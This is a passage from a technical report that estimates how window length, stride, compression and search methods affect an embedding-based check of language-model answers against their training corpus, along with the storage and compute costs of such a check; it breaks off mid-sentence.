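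The very poor results for TechQA at 64 tokens are partly due to answers being split between windows. By the formula above, only 28% of 47-token answers would fit entirely within a non-overlapping 64-token window, compared with 82% at 256 tokens. Long windows are also easier to retrieve correctly, since one 1,024-token window covers as much text as 16 windows of 64 tokens. Neither effect means that long windows have better embeddings, so their advantage for a filter is probably smaller than the table suggests.

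In medicine, too, the best window length depends on the type of question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found almost no overall difference between lengths from 64 to 2,048 tokens. But results for exam-style questions and others that depend on specific facts were best at 128 tokens and got steadily worse with longer windows, while results for research questions kept improving up to 2,048 tokens. In chemistry, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that 128-token windows did worse than longer ones and that the gains levelled off at medium to large sizes.

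A hallucination filter mostly checks specific facts, so the medical result is a reason to start with windows of about 128 tokens, though the chemistry result is a reason to test longer ones too.

### Where to put the boundaries

Semantic splitting looks for natural breaks in the text by embedding each sentence and starting a new window when two neighbouring sentences differ enough. *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Bao and Tu, 2024) compared it with windows made of a fixed number of sentences. Semantic splitting did clearly better on some artificial documents made by joining short, unrelated texts. On one set of these, it scored 81.9 for finding relevant documents, compared with 69.5 for fixed windows. Fixed windows did better on all four sets of natural documents, by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Letting consecutive fixed windows share one sentence made no notable difference.

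The result for joined texts matters here because a training corpus contains very many unrelated documents. But if the document boundaries are recorded, a program can end each window at the boundary. Qu and colleagues suggest doing the same for sections within a document, and this needs no extra embeddings.

Cutting windows at paragraph boundaries may also help. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites a comparison of 36 splitting methods in which groups of paragraphs scored about 0.46 on average for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, while windows of a fixed number of characters scored below 0.25. According to *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), the methods rank in largely the same order with a larger encoder as with a smaller one, so a better encoder doesn't make up for poor splitting.

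Plain token windows did much better in a larger test by Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight methods on collections of up to six million documents, mostly with 512-token windows that overlapped by 25 tokens. The table shows how often a search of web documents using the encoder EmbeddingGemma found relevant documents among its top 100 results.

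| Method | 10,000 documents | 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Token windows | 82.7% | 57.1% |
| Windows ending at sentence boundaries | 82.6% | 56.0% |
| Token windows with the document's title added | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Late chunking | 80.2% | 50.5% |
| Semantic splitting | 80.0% | 48.0% |

The advantage of simple methods over complex ones widened as the collection grew, which favours simple windows for a corpus with far more than a million documents. Adding the title is an easy way to restore a missing subject, since a window that contains only "the city" would then begin with "Berlin". The fall from 83% to 57% also suggests that a search through a whole training corpus may miss the passage that matters, whatever windows it uses, because a larger collection contains more text that looks relevant.

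### Embedding first and cutting afterwards

Late chunking, which did poorly in that test, is meant to give short windows the context they lack. An encoder normally processes each window separately. In Günther and colleagues' method, the encoder first processes the whole document, or as much as it can take (8,192 tokens for the encoders they used), so that each token's vector reflects the surrounding text. The program then averages the token vectors within each window. In the Berlin example, this raised the similarity of the two sentences that don't name the city from 0.71 to 0.82 and from 0.75 to 0.85.

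Across four search tasks and three encoders, late chunking raised the average ranking score for 256-token windows from 52.2 to 54.0 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues reproduced this kind of gain on the same tasks, but found that late chunking also made it harder to find the right place within a single document, because windows from the same document became less distinct.

This result is worrying for a filter because if late chunking moves every window in an article about Berlin closer to "Berlin", a false claim about the city will probably have more close neighbours too. The check needs to distinguish between statements about the same subject, but late chunking mainly strengthens the signal from the subject they share.

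Late chunking makes small strides easier to test because, once the encoder has produced the token vectors, a program can average them over windows of any length and stride without running the encoder again. It would still have to store an embedding for every window it kept.

### Several lengths at once

Kazanskii and Kasianov's idea of using several window lengths is reasonable, since no single length suits every question. If windows of each length overlap enough that every 40-token statement fits whole in at least one, a million tokens give 40,000 windows of 64 tokens, 4,600 of 256 and 1,000 of 1,024. Adding the two longer sets to an index of 64-token windows would therefore increase the number of embeddings by only 14%.

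Combining the results from different window lengths is the harder part. Each length would need its own distance limit, because a short claim tends to be farther from a long window than from a short one. A rule that accepts an answer if it passes at any length could fail as the combined image encoders did, because one length could accept answers that a better one had rejected. Requiring a pass at every length would reject true answers that only one length can match. A small classifier trained on the distances from all the lengths, using labelled answers, seems better than either rule.

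The filter could also choose windows after seeing the query, as *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does. It could use coarse windows to find a hundred candidates and then cut only those more finely, since cutting the whole corpus again for every answer would be infeasible. With 64-token windows and a stride of 16, each 256-token candidate gives 13 smaller windows, so the filter would compute 1,300 extra embeddings per claim. This would allow a small stride where it might help, provided the coarse search had found the right text.

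### What hallucination detectors do with windows

A detector that judges windows one at a time can raise a false alarm when the support for an answer is spread across several windows. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel et al., 2024) gives the example of an answer stating that Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791. One window of the source confirms that Washington is the capital, and another confirms the date. No single window supports the whole answer, so a detector that scores each window against the full answer would flag it, although the answer is true.

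Luna is a 440-million-parameter model trained to estimate, for each token of an answer, the probability that a given window supports it. It takes each token's highest probability across the windows, and then the lowest of these values across the answer:

$$P_H = 1 - \min_j \max_i p_j^i$$

Here $p_j^i$ is the support that window $i$ gives to token $j$, and $P_H$ is the estimated probability of a hallucination. Suppose the first window gives 0.9 to the words about the capital and 0.1 to the date, and the second does the reverse. If we judge the windows separately, each gives part of the answer a support of 0.1. Taking each token's maximum across the windows first gives 0.9 for both parts, so $P_H$ is 0.1.

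An embedding has no separate value for each token, so a distance check would have to apply the same idea to claims. It would split the answer into claims $c$, find the window nearest to each, and judge the answer by its worst claim:

$$D = \max_c \min_i d(c, w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the embedding of window $i$. The split must keep each claim whole. If the program looked up "Dante" and "born in Warsaw" separately, both could have close neighbours.

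Gerner and colleagues also check each claim separately. Their system retrieves the most relevant pieces of the source, and a trained model judges whether they imply the claim. On RAGTruth, the improved version reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for Luna. The two systems use different trained models, so the difference in scores isn't due to the windows alone.

The other evidence from detection doesn't favour any particular window length. Using windows didn't make sentence embeddings work in Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, and window length hardly affected QuCo-RAG's name counts.

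### A configuration to start with

A sensible first version would use 128-token windows with a stride of 64, restarting at the beginning of each document. Every statement of up to 65 tokens would then fit inside at least one window, which covers Gerner and colleagues' 60-token limit. The index would have one sixty-fourth as many entries as with a one-token stride. Windows of 64 tokens would be closer to the length of a claim, but they would need a stride of 5 to keep 60-token statements whole. Each window should begin with the document's title, if it has one. A program would also split the model's answer into claims and replace words like "it" with names.

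Windows of 256 tokens with a stride of 192 are the obvious alternative to test. They also keep every statement of up to 65 tokens whole and need a third as many entries, but each statement makes up a smaller share of its window.

The test should measure whether distance separates true claims from false ones, not whether the search finds the right document. It would need true claims worded differently from the corpus, and false versions of those claims with a name, date or number changed. Results for rare and common facts should be kept separate. The distance limit would need retuning for each window length.

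The stride is the easiest setting to test. Researchers could index a small corpus once at a stride of one token, then keep only every 8th, 64th or 128th window and calculate AUROC each time. The drop in AUROC as the stride increases would be the loss that Kazanskii and Kasianov could not estimate. If AUROC were close to 0.5 even at a stride of one, reducing the stride could not make the check work at that window length.

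## What would it cost to index every token position?

Storing one uncompressed embedding for every token of GPT-3's training corpus would take about 1.5 petabytes (1,500 terabytes). That much data fits on ordinary disks, but the fastest search methods need it in RAM, which would be extremely expensive. Computing the embeddings is a smaller problem, as long as the encoder doesn't process the same text hundreds of times.

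### What the image index cost

Kazanskii and Kasianov ran their image check on a laptop. Each embedding from their best encoder has 768 numbers of 4 bytes, or about 3 kilobytes, so the embeddings for the 1.28 million ImageNet pictures took up only 3.8 gigabytes. The whole method used 8 gigabytes because it also stores other statistics that take up about as much space.

Encoding one picture took 0.05 seconds, writing its embedding to the index took 0.005 seconds, and searching the index took 0.003 seconds, so running the encoder took most of the time. Kazanskii and Kasianov give a total of 140,800 seconds (39 hours) for encoding all 1.28 million pictures, but at 0.05 seconds each, that would take 64,000 seconds (about 18 hours). Either the total is too high or each picture really took 0.11 seconds.

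Either way, one laptop could do the job in a day or two. It could not index text at a one-token stride in that time, because just writing 499 billion embeddings one after another, at 0.005 seconds each, would take 79 years.

### Storage

The size of the index is the number of embeddings $n$, times the numbers in each embedding $d$, times the bytes per number $b$:

$$\text{bytes} = n \times d \times b$$

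Each embedding contains 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it takes 3,072 bytes. At a one-token stride, $n$ is almost equal to the number of tokens in the corpus. The table applies this calculation to four models whose developers have published the size of their training text. The last column assumes 30 TB hard drives and a single copy of the data.

| Training corpus | Tokens | Size of index | Drives needed |
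|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 207 billion | 0.64 PB | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 499 billion | 1.5 PB | about 50 |
| OLMo | 4.6 trillion | 14 PB | about 470 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 15 trillion | 46 PB | about 1,500 |

An English token is about four characters long, so the text of GPT-3's corpus takes up about 2 TB. The index would be more than 700 times larger.

Kazanskii and Kasianov called storage on this scale infeasible without compression. That seems too strong for disk storage, at least for a company that can afford to train such a model. Fifty drives, or even 1,500, cost little compared with the hardware used for training. For a university group, 46 PB is probably too expensive.

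Merging identical entries wouldn't shrink the index much if each entry represents a long stretch of text, because almost every long stretch is unique. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) makes this point about the nearest-neighbour language model, which stores one hidden state per token. That model's datastore has almost as many entries as the training text has tokens.

### How many tokens Wikipedia has

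Kazanskii and Kasianov also used English Wikipedia to show how demanding a one-token stride would be. In the first version of their paper, they gave its size as about 13.5 billion tokens, citing the TokTrack dataset. That figure is several times too high for this purpose.

*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) records the editing history of Wikipedia. It counts 13,545,349,787 tokens, which is every token ever written in the surviving articles up to October 2016, including those that editors later deleted. Only 7,746,908,047 (57%) remained at the end of that month.

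Even the lower number is too high for an index of readable text. TokTrack includes the markup that formats articles, such as the square brackets around links, and counts each special character as a separate token. When Khandelwal and colleagues prepared English Wikipedia as training text for a language model, they got about 2.87 billion tokens. The two counts use different rules for splitting words and come from different years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the second is much closer to the number of tokens a check would index.

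| Count of English Wikipedia | Tokens | Size of index at a one-token stride |
|---|---|---|
| Every token ever written | 13.5 billion | 42 TB |
| Tokens present in October 2016 | 7.7 billion | 24 TB |
| Text prepared for a language model | 2.87 billion | 8.8 TB |

The correction makes another of Kazanskii and Kasianov's statements more accurate. They estimated that language models' training corpora are 100 to 1,000 times larger than Wikipedia. GPT-3's corpus is 174 times the corrected Wikipedia count of 2.87 billion tokens, but only 37 times the original count of 13.5 billion. The January 2026 revision no longer cites TokTrack.

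### Encoding

The cost of running an encoder depends on its size and on how many tokens it processes. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, use a standard approximation of two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If the encoder reads each window separately, it processes every token once for each window that contains it. With windows of $w$ tokens and a stride of $s$, that is $w/s$ times. For an encoder with $P$ parameters and a corpus of $T$ tokens, the total is

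$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times P \times T \times \frac{w}{s}$$

Shao and colleagues tried two encoders with 110 million parameters. An encoder of that size would need about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations to encode GPT-3's corpus of 499 billion tokens in 256-token windows that don't overlap ($w/s = 1$). With a stride of one token, $w/s$ is 256, and the total rises to 2.8 × 10²² operations.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, because it also involves working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens from its corpus, so training it took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Encoding the corpus at a one-token stride would therefore take about 9% as much computation as training GPT-3. Encoding it in passages that don't overlap would take 0.035% as much.

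Indexing takes much more computation relative to training for small models, because the encoder's work doesn't shrink with the model being checked. Pythia-12B trained on about 300 billion tokens, and indexing its 207-billion-token corpus at a one-token stride would take 54% as much computation as training it. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and building its index would take 17% more computation than training it.

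Kusuma and colleagues needed 240 hours on three A100s, a type of graphics processor (GPU) common in AI research, to build the embedding index for RETAIN, the question-answering system that searches Pythia's corpus. That is 720 GPU-hours, at about 290 million tokens per GPU-hour. At the same speed, GPT-3's corpus would take 1,700 GPU-hours and a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 52,000. A thousand A100s could finish the larger job in a little over two days.

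Encoding a separate 256-token window starting at every token would multiply these times by 256. The thousand GPUs would need 18 days for GPT-3's corpus and about a year and a half for 15 trillion tokens. Kusuma and colleagues used a fairly large encoder, so a smaller one would be faster, but the factor of 256 would remain.

Most of that extra work is unnecessary, because an encoder already computes a vector for every token it reads. A program that keeps these vectors separate gets one for every token position in a single pass. It stores as many vectors as it would with a one-token stride, but encoding takes hardly more computation than it does for windows that don't overlap.

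Khandelwal and colleagues built their datastore in this way, using the language model itself. The model read blocks of 3,072 tokens, and they stored hidden states only for tokens with at least 1,536 tokens before them in the block, so that each state reflected a reasonable amount of earlier text. This implies that the model processed each token about twice. With a separate 3,072-token block for every position, it would have processed each token about 3,072 times.

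A single pass takes little compute only if the model is small, though. By the same approximation, running GPT-3 once over its own corpus would take 1.7 × 10²³ operations, which is 55% of the compute used to train it and six times as much as the wasteful method with the small encoder. The developers couldn't avoid this pass by saving the hidden states during training, because the model keeps changing and the early states would no longer match those of the final model. The compute required is a serious drawback, since hidden states did better than sentence embeddings in the detection tests.

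Token vectors from a small encoder avoid this computation, but each one mainly represents a single token in its context, not a whole window. Averaging them into window embeddings, as late chunking does, saves computation but doesn't reduce storage.

### Search

The simplest search compares the query with every stored embedding. For 499 billion embeddings, that takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per query and requires reading all 1.5 PB. An approximate search avoids most of these comparisons but may miss some neighbours.

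Kazanskii and Kasianov used an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, a graph that links each embedding to a few dozen others near it. A search starts at a fixed entry point, measures the distance from the query to each linked embedding, and moves to the closest. It repeats this until no link leads any closer to the query. Crossing millions of embeddings by short links alone would take many steps, so the index has several layers. The top layer contains only a few embeddings, with links that span large distances, and each layer below contains more. The search finds roughly the right area in the top layer and refines its position on the way down.

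If each layer has 16 times as many embeddings as the one above, an index of 1.28 million embeddings needs about 5 layers, one of 499 billion about 10, and one of 15 trillion about 11. Search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size because multiplying the collection by 16 adds only one layer. If Kazanskii and Kasianov's search time of 0.003 seconds grew this way, searching GPT-3's corpus would take about 0.006 seconds.

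Measurements on large text collections are in the same range. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a language model that looks up similar text while it writes. RETRO uses a different kind of approximate index, and a search of its database takes 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a filter that looked up 20 claims one after another would add 0.2 seconds to an answer. Looking up every token of a 458-token answer would add 4.6 seconds, about as long as OLMoTrace takes to find exact matches.

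If the search misses the closest embedding, the answer seems farther from the training text than it is, so the check may reject an answer it should have accepted. The check can't accept an answer that it would have rejected after a complete search, as long as it uses exact distances to the neighbours it does find.

These speeds depend on keeping the index in memory. A graph search jumps between embeddings stored in unpredictable places, and each jump takes roughly a thousand times longer on a solid-state drive than in memory. The 1.5 PB index would fill the memory of about 770 servers with 2 TB each. The index for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 23,000 such servers.

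An index can be split across servers without changing the results. Shao and colleagues searched each part of their index separately and merged the lists. They prove that this gives the same results as searching one large index when the comparison is exhaustive. Any embedding among the N nearest overall is also among the N nearest on its own server, so collecting N from each is enough. But every query has to go to every server, because the nearest embedding could be on any of them. The user still gets a quick answer, while the total work grows with the number of servers and much of the advantage of logarithmic search disappears.

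Another option is to leave most of the index on disk and design the graph to need fewer reads. *DiskANN++* (2023) tests such a system with memory normally limited to 10% of the data's size. To index a billion embeddings within this limit, the researchers built the index in ten slices and merged them. For GPT-3's corpus at a one-token stride, 10% would still be about 150 TB of memory.

### Indexes that researchers have built

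Nobody appears to have indexed a large language model's whole training corpus at every token position. The largest text indexes store one embedding per passage. Borgeaud and colleagues split RETRO's 1.75 trillion tokens into 64-token pieces because this reduces storage and computation "by a large linear factor". The index then needs about 27 billion embeddings instead of 1.75 trillion.

Shao and colleagues built MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and other sources. They split it into passages of up to 256 words and encoded them with a 177-million-parameter model. By the formula above, encoding took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The embeddings occupy 12.4 TB. At 3,072 bytes per embedding, that implies about 4 billion embeddings.

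Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* that even this index needs more than 12 TB of memory to avoid searches that last minutes, which rules it out for most academic groups. Their alternative, CompactDS, has 1.9 billion passages of 256 words, selected mainly for quality. They put its uncompressed embeddings at 5.4 TB, which they consider too much to hold in memory, so they search a compressed version that fits in 456 GB.

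The table compares these indexes with the hypothetical one for GPT-3. The sizes are for uncompressed embeddings, and "about" or "at least" marks an estimate. The RETRO estimate assumes 768 numbers per embedding. The RETAIN estimate assumes 1,024 numbers per embedding and chunks of 512 tokens, the most its encoder can read.

| Index | Text | Unit | Embeddings | Size | Hardware or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
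| Nearest-neighbour language model, small | 103 million tokens | Token | 103 million | about 0.4 TB | 2 hours on one CPU, after encoding |
| Nearest-neighbour language model, Wikipedia | 2.87 billion tokens | Token | about 2.9 billion | about 12 TB | Compressed to about 0.2 TB |
| RETAIN | 207 billion tokens | Chunk | at least 400 million | at least 1.7 TB | 240 hours on three A100s |
| CompactDS | 380 billion words | 256 words | 1.9 billion | 5.4 TB | 456 GB of memory, compressed |
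| MassiveDS | 1.4 trillion tokens | Up to 256 words | about 4 billion | 12.4 TB | 12.4 TB of memory |
| RETRO | 1.75 trillion tokens | 64 tokens | about 27 billion | about 84 TB | 10 milliseconds per search |
| GPT-3's corpus (hypothetical) | 499 billion tokens | Token | 499 billion | 1,500 TB | about 770 servers with 2 TB of memory |

The hypothetical index would have 18 times as many embeddings as RETRO's and over 170 times as many as Khandelwal and colleagues' larger datastore, but building it would not be the bottleneck either. Their smaller datastore took about two hours to index on one processor once the hidden states were ready. They note that this time grows in proportion to the number of entries and that the work is easy to divide among machines. At the same rate, 499 billion entries would take about 9,700 processor-hours, or ten hours on a thousand processors.

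A keyword index takes far less computation to build. Kusuma and colleagues indexed the same 207 billion tokens by keyword in two hours on a single processor running 68 tasks at once, whereas the embeddings took 240 hours. Embedding search also took about ten times as long as keyword search, so they examined fewer results from it. Since keyword search often finds facts about named things at least as well, an embedding index has to catch a fair number of additional errors to justify the extra computation.

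A one-token stride is already practical for an encyclopedia. Indexing every token of English Wikipedia with 768-number embeddings would take 8.8 TB, less than MassiveDS, and Khandelwal and colleagues have shown that a datastore with an entry for every Wikipedia token can work. An index of that size would be enough to test longer strides before anyone pays for a larger index.

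## How far can the cost be cut?

An index with an entry for every token of a 15-trillion-token corpus takes 46 petabytes uncompressed. Compression can reduce that to about 1 petabyte, and also storing only one entry per 64 tokens reduces it to 15 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of eight large servers. Storage alone doesn't rule out the check. But most ways of saving space either make the distances less accurate or drop entries, which matters most for rare facts because they may have only one supporting passage.

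### Shorter codes

The simplest way to save storage is to store each number in an embedding in 2 bytes instead of 4. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that a search of one collection of 768-number embeddings stored this way still found 99.94% of the true ten nearest neighbours, so there is hardly any reason to store full precision.

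Product quantisation saves much more by replacing groups of numbers with codes. Suppose an embedding is (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6). The program splits it into two pairs, (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.6). Each pair has its own list of typical pairs, which the program made earlier by clustering a sample of embeddings. If the closest match for the first pair is number 3 on its list, (1, 0), and the closest for the second is number 7 on its list, (−0.5, 0.5), the index stores only "3, 7". From then on, it treats the embedding as (1, 0, −0.5, 0.5).

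Real lists usually have 256 entries, so each entry's number fits in one byte. Splitting 768 numbers into 64 groups of 12 gives a 64-byte code, 48 times smaller than the original. GPT-3's corpus would then need 32 TB at a one-token stride, and 15 trillion tokens would need 960 TB. Searching is also faster, because the program compares each group of the query with the 256 entries on its list once, then gets the distance to any stored embedding by adding 64 of the results.

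These sizes cover only the codes. In a graph index, 32 links of 6 bytes each would add 192 bytes per entry, three times the size of the code. An inverted-file index avoids the links by grouping the embeddings into clusters and searching only the clusters nearest to the query.

RaBitQ, a more recent method, can store each number in an embedding as a single bit. It rotates all the embeddings in the same random way, which spreads the information evenly, and then records only whether each number is positive or negative. A 768-number embedding takes 104 bytes, including 8 bytes of extra information. According to *SAQ* (2025), RaBitQ's distance estimates are unbiased, meaning not systematically too high or too low. Versions with more bits per number also record roughly how large each number is.

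*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method. It also starts with a random rotation, then rounds each number to one of a few preset values and uses one bit per number to correct for the rounding.

### What the errors do to the check

The table converts the published error formulas into errors in cosine distance for 768-number embeddings. The typical error comes from Zandieh and colleagues' figures. The error limit comes from an empirical formula for RaBitQ in *RaanA* (2025), $5.75/(\sqrt{d}\,2^b)$, where each of the $d$ numbers is stored in $b$ bits.

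| Bits per number | Bytes per embedding | Size for 15 trillion tokens | Typical error, TurboQuant | Error limit, RaBitQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 1.6 PB | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.0 PB | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 392 | 5.9 PB | 0.008 | 0.01 |

An error of 0.045 is large for this purpose. When Frias changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", the embedding moved by only 0.04. One-bit codes would hide a difference of that size, while four-bit codes would mostly preserve it.

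Searching for the nearest entry makes the problem worse, because the search tends to return entries whose distances have been underestimated. Suppose 1,000 passages lie at a true distance of 0.20 from a false answer. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 1,000 one-bit estimates would typically be about 0.05, and a check with a limit of 0.1 would accept the answer. With four-bit codes, the lowest estimate would be about 0.175, which is above the limit. An approximate search with exact distances can only make an answer look too far from the training text, but compressed distances can also make it look too close.

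Researchers disagree about which method is best. Zandieh and colleagues found that TurboQuant beat both product quantisation and RaBitQ at finding the true nearest neighbour. In *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues reply that one version of TurboQuant is a special case of EDEN, a method they published in 2022, and that EDEN with two bits is more accurate than the other version of TurboQuant with three bits. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) also reports the strongest guarantee for EDEN, with RaBitQ close behind. By the same conversion as in the table, EDEN's typical one-bit error would be about 0.027, which is better than 0.045 but still too large for the check to detect many changed facts.

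The remedy is to use the codes only to select candidates, and then measure those exactly. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) explains that RaBitQ's error limit gives a lowest plausible distance for each entry, so a search can skip entries that are almost certainly too far away. With L = 0.15 and one-bit codes, a neighbourhood check would exclude any entry with an estimated distance above 0.25, include any below 0.05, and measure only the rest exactly. The limit holds with high probability rather than certainty, so it would sometimes fail in an index with trillions of entries.

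### Rare tokens

Nishida and colleagues measured how product quantisation affects rare tokens. They built a nearest-neighbour language model from about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text and compressed each 1,600-number hidden state to 64 bytes. The rarer the next token was, the further the compressed vector tended to be from the original. This is probably because the typical values used to approximate each vector come from clustering, so they mostly reflect common cases.

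Rare tokens also had more scattered hidden states. For tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, the nearest stored entry usually had a different next token, and more than half the time the right token was missing even among 1,024 neighbours. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times in the datastore. Where it was the correct next token, its average probability was 0.029 from the neighbours and 0.320 from the language model alone. For "song", which occurred 67,141 times, the average was higher from the neighbours (0.525) than from the model (0.421).

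Compression is probably only a small part of the explanation. The correlation between a token's compression error and how much the neighbours improved its prediction was just −0.20. The compression was severe, at about 100 to 1 if the original numbers took 4 bytes each.

Even so, the pattern is bad for a hallucination filter. If only one passage supports a rare fact, a single large error can push that passage beyond the limit, and the filter will reject a true answer. It hardly matters if the codes distort some of the 1,000 passages that support a common fact.

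RaBitQ and TurboQuant may treat rare tokens more evenly, because they use a random rotation instead of learned lists and their error formulas apply to any vector. But some versions of RaBitQ encode each embedding's difference from a cluster centre, and the error grows with that difference, so outliers could still have larger errors. Repeating Nishida and colleagues' measurement with these codes would help settle this.

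### Indexes of this size in practice

Compression has made it possible to index every token in a language model's training corpus. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) indexed all 207 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile, using hidden states from Pythia-6.9B. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the uncompressed index would have taken 3.4 PB at 4 bytes per number. They reduced each hidden state to 256 numbers, applied product quantisation, and split the index into parts that many processors could search at once. They used the index to train another model, not to detect false answers.

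Companies also run larger indexes for other purposes. *UBASE* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's search system. Its largest index has 1.17 trillion embeddings, more than twice the number of tokens in GPT-3's corpus. This index takes up 5.1 PB on solid-state drives and handles 1 to 10 queries per second, with up to 100 seconds allowed for each. Another index, for searching pretraining data, keeps 52 billion text embeddings in 100 TB of memory and handles more than 100,000 queries per second, with a target of under 100 milliseconds each.

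These indexes take up about 4,400 and 1,900 bytes per embedding, so 64 bytes is optimistic for a complete system. At 1,900 bytes, a one-token index of 15 trillion tokens would take 29 PB.

Tian and colleagues put the price of cloud memory at about $6.70 per gigabyte per month, compared with $0.10 for solid-state storage. Storing 960 TB of codes would therefore cost about $6.4 million a month in memory, or about $96,000 on solid-state drives.

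### Fewer entries

A longer stride saves more space than any compression code. With a stride of 64 tokens, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens gives about 234 billion windows. At 64 bytes each, they take up 15 TB, or one byte per token, compared with about four bytes per token for the text itself. As long as the windows are long enough to keep each statement whole, the main loss is that the index may not include the best-placed window.

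Another option is to remove entries that add little. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* tests greedy merging on datastores that hold one hidden state per token. The program finds each entry's nearest neighbours and deletes any that have the same next token as the entry and haven't already been merged, as described in *Efficient Machine Translation Domain Adaptation* (2022). In the tests, this removed 40% of a Wikipedia datastore and raised perplexity by only 0.2 points. The same reduction on a second dataset raised it by 0.7 points.

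Merging should mostly preserve rare facts, because an entry with no close match stays in the index. But it distorts the number of neighbours within L, so each remaining entry would have to record how many it replaced. It also requires a search for every entry, which means building the full index first. Text windows have no next token to compare, so merging them by distance alone might delete "Withhold the study drug" as a near copy of "Administer the study drug".

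Deleting exact duplicates before indexing is safer because it leaves the distance to the nearest text unchanged. It also avoids encoding the same passage twice. The index should still record the number of copies, since models tend to answer more accurately about things their training text mentions often.

Indexing only factual or reference material gives the largest saving. Storing a 64-byte code for every token of English Wikipedia would take about 184 GB, which fits in the memory of one server. But a program that selects "factual" pages from a web corpus could easily discard the only page about an obscure person, and the filter would then reject true statements about them.

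### Searching in two stages

The check could also keep the permanent index small by splitting only the retrieved passages into overlapping windows. A keyword index or a coarse vector index could select 1,000 passages for each claim. The check would then embed a window starting at each token in those passages and measure its exact distance from the claim.

Each 256-token passage contains 129 windows of 128 tokens, so the check would compute 129,000 temporary embeddings for 1,000 passages. These would take up about 0.4 GB, compared with 1.5 PB for a permanent one-token index of GPT-3's corpus.

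The computation is more substantial. With late chunking, the encoder reads each passage once and processes 256,000 tokens per claim. At the speed of Kusuma and colleagues' encoder, that takes about three seconds on one A100, whereas encoding every window separately would take more than three minutes. Even with late chunking, an answer with 20 claims would need about a minute unless several processors shared the work. Using 100 candidates instead of 1,000 would cut that minute to about six seconds.

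For a popular chatbot, this approach saves storage but not computation. After about two million claims, or 100,000 answers with 20 claims each, the encoder would have processed as many tokens as GPT-3's whole corpus contains. Saving the embeddings of frequently retrieved passages would reduce repeated encoding.

Two-stage search suits the neighbourhood check well because the final distances have no compression error. But the first stage can miss the relevant passage, making a true answer look unsupported. Using keywords and embeddings together should reduce this risk. Tian and colleagues tested the combination on three search tasks, using a ranking score where 1 is perfect.

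| Task | Keywords | Embeddings | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.304 | 0.232 | 0.333 |
| FIQA | 0.239 | 0.198 | 0.328 |
| Quora | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.867 |

### Exact-text indexes

An exact-text index stores no embeddings. It usually uses a suffix array, the sorted list that Zhang and colleagues used to count phrases. In "the cat saw the dog", the words start at positions 1 to 5. Sorting these positions by the text that starts at each one gives "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog", so the array is 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. The two occurrences of "the" are together at the end, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 44 steps for 15 trillion positions.

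Min and colleagues report that Infini-gram, the suffix-array system that QuCo-RAG used, answers queries over 4 trillion tokens in milliseconds. Its index is about six times as large as the text, according to *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that reduces the index to 44% of the text's size. That system stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, along with a rearranged and compressed copy of the text from which it can recover the missing entries.

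Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors, and the index takes up 20 TB. An index of 15 trillion tokens would take up about 26 TB.

The smaller index is slower, because recovering the missing entries takes many scattered reads from disk. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a 1,000-character string takes 8 seconds on one collection and 25 on another. Retrieving a 3,000-character extract takes up to 4.5 seconds. The system counts single strings and retrieves the documents that contain them, so to check whether two names occur together, a program would have to retrieve the documents with the rarer name and search them for the other.

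Exact matching has no compression error, so it finds a name that appears once in the corpus as reliably as a common one. But it misses paraphrases and alternative names, as in the studies that counted words and names. It also gives a count instead of a distance, so a near miss looks the same as no match.

### Models that imitate the index

A more drastic option is to train a model to predict what the index would return, and then delete the index. *Memory Decoder* (2025) introduced a small model that imitates the next-token probabilities of a nearest-neighbour language model. *MLP Memory* (2025) does much the same with a network that takes the language model's hidden state as its input. Wei and colleagues extended Memory Decoder to 6.9 billion parameters, using their index of the Pile to produce the training targets. At each position, the training minimises

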